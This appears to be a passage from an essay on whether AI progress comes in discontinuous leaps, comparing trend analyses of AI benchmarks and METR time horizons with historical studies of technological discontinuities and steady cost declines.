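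An index that averages over many tests hides most of these jumps, much as world output hides a leap in one industry. Yudkowsky could fairly object that the ability that matters may be one of those tested rather than the average. Christiano could answer that a system able to do most human work would need to be good at nearly everything the index tests.

### A steeper slope and a small step

The switch to reasoning models changed the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, with a one-off step up at the switch and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards.

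On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the index's new trend line was at 137.3 and the old one was at about 132.6. The step between them was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

The steeper slope mattered far more. The old trend would have reached about 146 in November 2026, and would not have reached Fable 5.2's score until early 2031.

| What is compared | Lead in points | Lead in time |
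|---|---|---|
| The step to reasoning models, against the old line | 4.7 | 9 months |
| Fable 5.2, against the line for reasoning models | 6 | 5 months |
| Fable 5.2, against the old line continued to 2026 | 28 | 4.3 years |

In 2026 the field was more than four years ahead of the 2024 trend. The gain was spread over many records, each less than seven points above the one before in Epoch AI's data. A new trend line drawn after the first few reasoning models would have forecast 2026 well, while the old line would have been far too low. Following AI Impacts' rule of starting a new trend at the third fast point would have meant switching lines in the spring of 2025.

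It is clearer that progress sped up than by how much. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which used older models whose scores are very uncertain, was that the rate rose from 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. Several other accelerating curves fit the data almost as well as the two lines. The measure that showed no change, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and has only a year of results from before the switch. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and maths, where computers can check the answers and companies can train their models on the results, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

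The data are also not enough to determine which change at the companies caused the acceleration. Within the same few months, the companies began using much more computing power to answer each question, relied more on training by trial and error, and had models write out their reasoning. Some of the acceleration may therefore have come from an increase in inputs such as computing power, as part of AlphaGo's jump did.

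### METR's time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its set of tasks in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

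Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, including this one. Its earlier analysis put the speed-up at 40%, starting in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Its later estimate of a slope two to three times as steep would shorten it to between 2 and 3.5 months. A one-day horizon grows to about five days in a year if it doubles every five months, and to sixteen days if it doubles every three.

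The 20-step calculation helps to explain why the horizon can grow so fast. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes half of the tasks that have ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, though going from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a test of single steps.

Years ahead of trend is a poor measure of jumps in the time horizon, as it is for other fast-moving metrics. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would have to grow a billionfold at once to be ten years ahead. A model that went from day-long to month-long tasks in one release would be less than two years ahead, though companies and governments would have good reason to call it a leap.

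### Release dates and true dates

All these curves use the models' release dates, but the companies had the abilities earlier. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for an internal system called Model 4. Anthropic had just released a variant of Model 3, and METR had tested an early version of that variant that was better at AI research than the public one. OpenAI's matrix result also came from an unreleased model.

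A constant delay between finishing and releasing models would shift the whole curve without changing its slope or adding jumps, but a changing delay would distort it. If a company that had always released its models six months after finishing them released one immediately, the public index would jump by seven points, more than Fable 5.2's lead over the trend, even if the company's internal progress had been smooth. If the company instead held its best model back for an extra six months, public progress would seem to stall while internal progress continued. Christiano said in 2021 that he expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each public step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release models. On that view, a sudden public step is weak evidence of a sudden advance.

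## How often leaps occur across many technologies

Christiano and Yudkowsky each chose cases that suited their argument. Learning how often technologies leap requires counting leaps across many of them, including the unremarkable ones, and several researchers have tried to do this. One group found a huge leap in about a third of the trends it studied, while others found that costs fall steadily enough to forecast. The findings differ mostly because the researchers chose technologies in different ways and measured different things.

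### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts started from its roughly ninety suggestions, completed 21 case studies, from ship size to syphilis treatment, and examined 38 trends.

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Separate events | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years ahead of trend | 88 | 63 | 20 |
| At least 100 years ahead | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Robust, of either size | 20 | 15 | 16 |
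| Robust and at least 100 years ahead | 14 | 10 | 12 |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can cause several. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, was a leap in the speed of carrying both passengers and weapons.

The total of 88 depends heavily on a few subjects. At least 45 of the discontinuities come from just seven trends, in the heights of structures, the sizes of Royal Navy ships and the lengths of bridges. The 17 in naval ships all disappear if one extends a hyperbola instead of a straight line or an exponential. The ten large and robust events are a better basis for argument:

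| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
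| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

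AI Impacts finished this work in April 2020, so the list could not include AlphaFold 2 or the matrix multiplication result of 2026.

### What the ten events share

Four of the ten concern speed across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' explanation is that a machine's speed counts only once it can cross the whole ocean. The Wright Flyer's top speed of about 30 mph roughly matched the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

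The same thing happened with missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Once rockets had the range, the record speed for crossing the ocean had to jump by a huge amount. The first intercontinental missile cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. People could have predicted this jump by tracking the speed of rockets, but not by tracking only the fastest way to cross the ocean.

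Two other leaps, the atomic bomb and high-temperature superconductors, came from new physics. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related material did so above 90 kelvin.

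The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were leaps that few people had a practical use for. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians, so it accepted a small shell, poor accuracy and a barrel that needed frequent replacement in return for range. AI Impacts suspects that engineers could have built such a gun some time earlier, but nobody thought it worthwhile.

A leap also often marks the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before its leap and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and in the oldest case the faster progress did not last. The Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids within about a century, but nobody built anything taller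 for nearly 4,000 years after that.

### Why the sample exaggerates

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained a large, robust leap. AI Impacts warns against applying this rate to technologies in general, because people had suggested these technologies for seeming sudden, and the researchers dropped the weaker suggestions before they collected data. AI Impacts therefore treats 32% as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

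Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives the same warning about the *Great Eastern*, which somebody had brought to his attention because it was surprising. Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, also examined how long it takes to travel round the world, and found four possible leaps:

| Year | Change | Years ahead, counting days saved | Years ahead, counting percentages saved |
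|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later explorers followed the first two | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains replaced expeditions | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aeroplanes replaced ships | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin's orbit cut the time needed to circle the Earth from days to under two hours, yet it was only a year ahead of trend when measured by time saved. That trend would soon have predicted negative journey times, so percentage reductions are a better guide. Sempere trusts only the figures from 1870 onward, because earlier records are poor.

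AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in 18 of the 38 trends it studied, although it had expected to find some there. Penicillin did not cause one in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug was already effective, though unpleasant to take. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of a very short trend.

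AI Impacts may also have missed some leaps, because it studied many trends for only part of their history. It found several leaps where it had not particularly been looking, which led it to think that leaps were more common than it had believed.

### Fifty technologies from a general list

Sempere later tried to avoid this selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for sudden progress. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had ever leapt. He thought 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the leaps big, which is 24% of the sample.

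He then guessed that a third of the 12 would prove to be large and robust if someone collected proper data. That is 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

Sempere's guess of a third can be checked against the AI Impacts survey, which one of its researchers noticed had covered eight of his technologies. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big leaps, and the survey found large, robust discontinuities in three of those seven. If the same share of his 12 plausible big leaps held up, the total would be about 5 in 50, or 10%. But in the survey as a whole, 12 of the 15 trends with a large discontinuity had a robust one, and that ratio would give nearly 10 in 50, or 19%. The first check is better because it compares the same technologies, though it uses only seven.

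Sempere's method relies on his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in leaps made him see too many. He also counted fast progress over several years as a leap. He included radar because governments spent heavily on it during the Second World War and each version improved quickly on the last. On AI Impacts' measure, each version might have been only slightly ahead of the one before. But he thinks the test of robustness excludes real leaps that are poorly recorded, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press reached Europe.

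His categories also vary in breadth, from condoms to all of robotics. When he compared the broad and narrow ones, he found big leaps in 24% of each, even though a broad category contains more inventions and so has more chances to include a leap.

### Steps and waits

Some academics have avoided relying on suggestions by choosing markets first and then recording every technology in them. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. Some are over a century old, and together they have 804 years of data. For each technology, the paper records the best commercial product's performance on the quality buyers cared about most, such as light per watt or dots per inch.

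Performance often stayed flat for years and then rose in a step. The team therefore built a model called Step And Wait, which predicts how long the next flat period will last and how large the next step will be. To test it, they hid the last five years of each record and compared nine forecasting methods. Assuming that nothing would change gave a typical error about half that of a fitted exponential curve, and Step And Wait did slightly better. When the team gave the models extra information, such as the number of rival technologies, Step And Wait's typical error fell to less than half that of the exponential.

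This looks like strong support for people who expect leaps, but these steps are not usually leaps in AI Impacts' sense. Because AI Impacts' formula subtracts the elapsed years, a typical step after a typical wait only puts a technology back on trend. To be ten years ahead, a step has to be much larger than usual, and how much larger depends on the normal pace. These figures use the average steps and waits of Sood and colleagues:

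| Technology | Average wait | Average step | Step needed to be 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 years | 12% | 18% |
| Optical storage | 10.8 years | 3.6-fold | 12-fold |
| Liquid-crystal monitors | 3.3 years | 65% | 7.5-fold |
| Inkjet printers | 2.2 years | 2.5-fold | 160-fold |
| Fibre-optic data transfer | 1.9 years | 9-fold | A millionfold |

Fibre optics typically improved ninefold in one step without leaving its trend, whereas an incandescent lamp only 18% better than the last would have been a moderate discontinuity. A company selling the older cables could reasonably have called each ninefold step sudden, so a step can be sudden without breaking a trend.

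### Costs that fall steadily

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, studied cost instead of performance. They collected unit prices or costs, such as those of a transistor or a kilogram of plastic, for 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. They included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production figures.

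They then took each past date in turn, fitted several formulas to the data up to that date and forecast the later figures. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors were large but grew in a regular way, so the team could estimate how wrong a forecast was likely to be. From data ending in 2009, they forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents.

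Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took most of their data from the same database, so the two results are not independent. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Their model treats progress as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

Each shock changes the starting point for every later year, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. The model described the errors well in more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. Trends sometimes changed abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. A technology can also transform an industry through steady improvement, without a leap. The price of solar panels fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, and from 1980 onward it fell by about 10% a year on average.

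A leap is very unlikely under this model. Farmer and Lafond found that the usual shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, on a logarithmic scale. If a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year, the usual shock is worth about one year of progress, so getting ten years ahead in a single year would take a shock about ten times the usual size. Shocks that follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, practically never get that large. If cost falls by only 2% a year, the shock needs to be nearly six times the usual size, and the chance in any year is still below one in a hundred million.

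Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme shocks were more common than a bell curve implies. They did find that good years tend to follow good years, which resembles the link AI Impacts saw between leaps and faster progress, though on a far smaller scale.

### Why both findings can hold

Unit cost is a broader measure than the best product's performance. A new process may suddenly halve the cost at one factory, but the industry's average cost falls only as other factories adopt it. A product's cost also combines materials, labour, energy and equipment, so a sharp fall in one of them lowers the total by a smaller percentage. Averaging costs over a year hides some of the remaining jumps, as Farmer and Lafond point out for their data.

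The cost records also tend to miss the period in which leaps are most likely. A technology entered the 2013 database only once it was made in quantity and had a published price, so an atomic bomb or the first transatlantic cable could not have qualified. The requirement that costs be clearly falling removed 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The sample is narrow, since 39 of the remaining 53 are chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. The record of mid-twentieth-century petrochemical plants is a poor guide to how a new kind of machine might improve.

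Step And Wait has the opposite bias because it tracks only the product that is best on one quality. This record changes only when someone sells a better product, so even an industry that improves its designs every week will show flat periods and steps. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no small improvements between the steps.

### Rare in one technology, common across many

AI Impacts calculated how often large, robust leaps occurred in each trend and found an average of 0.001 a year, or about a 1% chance per trend per decade. Sempere reached the same figure by another method. For the technologies with a big leap, except printing, he measured the time to the leap from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance a year. He thought only about one technology in ten ever has a large, robust leap, so the chance for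 a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year.

The agreement is partly luck. AI Impacts found leaps in three times as large a share of its trends, but it followed some of them for thousands of years, which lowers the yearly rate. Sempere's calculation also assumes that a leap is equally likely in every year of a technology's life, an assumption he doubted.

At a rate of 0.1% a year, someone who follows one technology through a 40-year career has about a 4% chance of seeing a large leap in it, while someone who follows a thousand technologies should see one a year on average. The same rate may therefore explain why an engineer has never seen a leap and a historian can list dozens.

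Leaps also contribute more progress than their number suggests. In AI Impacts' data, large, robust leaps made up 1.4% of new records but accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. The sample's bias affects these figures too. If ordinary technologies leap about a third as often, as Sempere's estimate implies, leaps would account for nearer 4 or 5% of progress.

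The academic studies are too small to test a rate of 0.1% a year, so they do not contradict it. The 53 cost records contain about 1,000 years of data, so that rate implies about one large leap in the whole collection, and finding none would not be surprising. The 804 years of data behind Step And Wait are also too few to test the rate.

For AI, Sempere raised his general estimate of the chance of a large, robust leap from 10% to 30%, and the yearly chance, assuming one happens, from 1% to 2%. Together these give about 6% per decade. He said the adjustment was not principled, and one of his reasons for it was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. That reason looks weak now, because GPT-3 was only eight months ahead of the trend in model size.

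### Does more effort make leaps rarer?

Christiano expects fewer leaps where more people and money are already at work. AI Impacts lists this as an unanswered question, but its data provide some evidence. Its 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six trends that came closer to measuring what the product was for averaged 0.3. This fits Christiano's view, since people presumably try hardest to improve what a product is for. But features are also easier to measure, and people may have suggested those trends because they had visibly jumped.

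Some of the ten large events came from projects that few people were pursuing, and others from heavily funded or crowded fields. Hardly anyone else was trying to build a ship like the *Great Eastern*, and the Atlantic telegraph depended on one businessman, Cyrus Field, who kept raising money after the public had lost confidence. The atomic bomb, however, came from one of the most expensive projects in history. The 1987 superconductor appeared after a discovery the year before had drawn a rush of researchers into the field, which may have helped to cause the leap.

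Sood and colleagues found that when more technologies compete in a market, each one improves in smaller steps, which fits Christiano's view. But the waits between steps also get longer, so each technology improves more slowly. They attribute this to rivals dividing a limited pool of money and researchers. If so, more competing technologies could mean less effort on each one, and the smaller steps would not support Christiano's view. They had no data on research spending, which they named as a limitation.

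The cost data weakly suggest that fast-improving technologies are a little steadier when shocks are measured in years of progress. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the usual yearly shock equals about 1.8 years of progress when cost falls by 2% a year, but only 0.8 years when it falls by about 40%. Fast-improving technologies may also attract more investment, though nobody recorded how much.

Cumulative production is a rough stand-in for effort. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that cost forecasts based on time and those based on cumulative production usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. So when costs fell faster than the time trend predicted, extra production usually did not explain the difference. This is a weak test, however, because production tends to grow by a steady percentage each year, which makes the two forecasts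 nearly the same.

None of these datasets settles the question. A proper test would need yearly performance and yearly spending for a few hundred technologies, chosen without knowing whether they had leapt. If each technology had a 0.1% chance of a large leap each year, 300 technologies followed for 50 years would produce about 15, which might be just enough to compare crowded fields with neglected ones.
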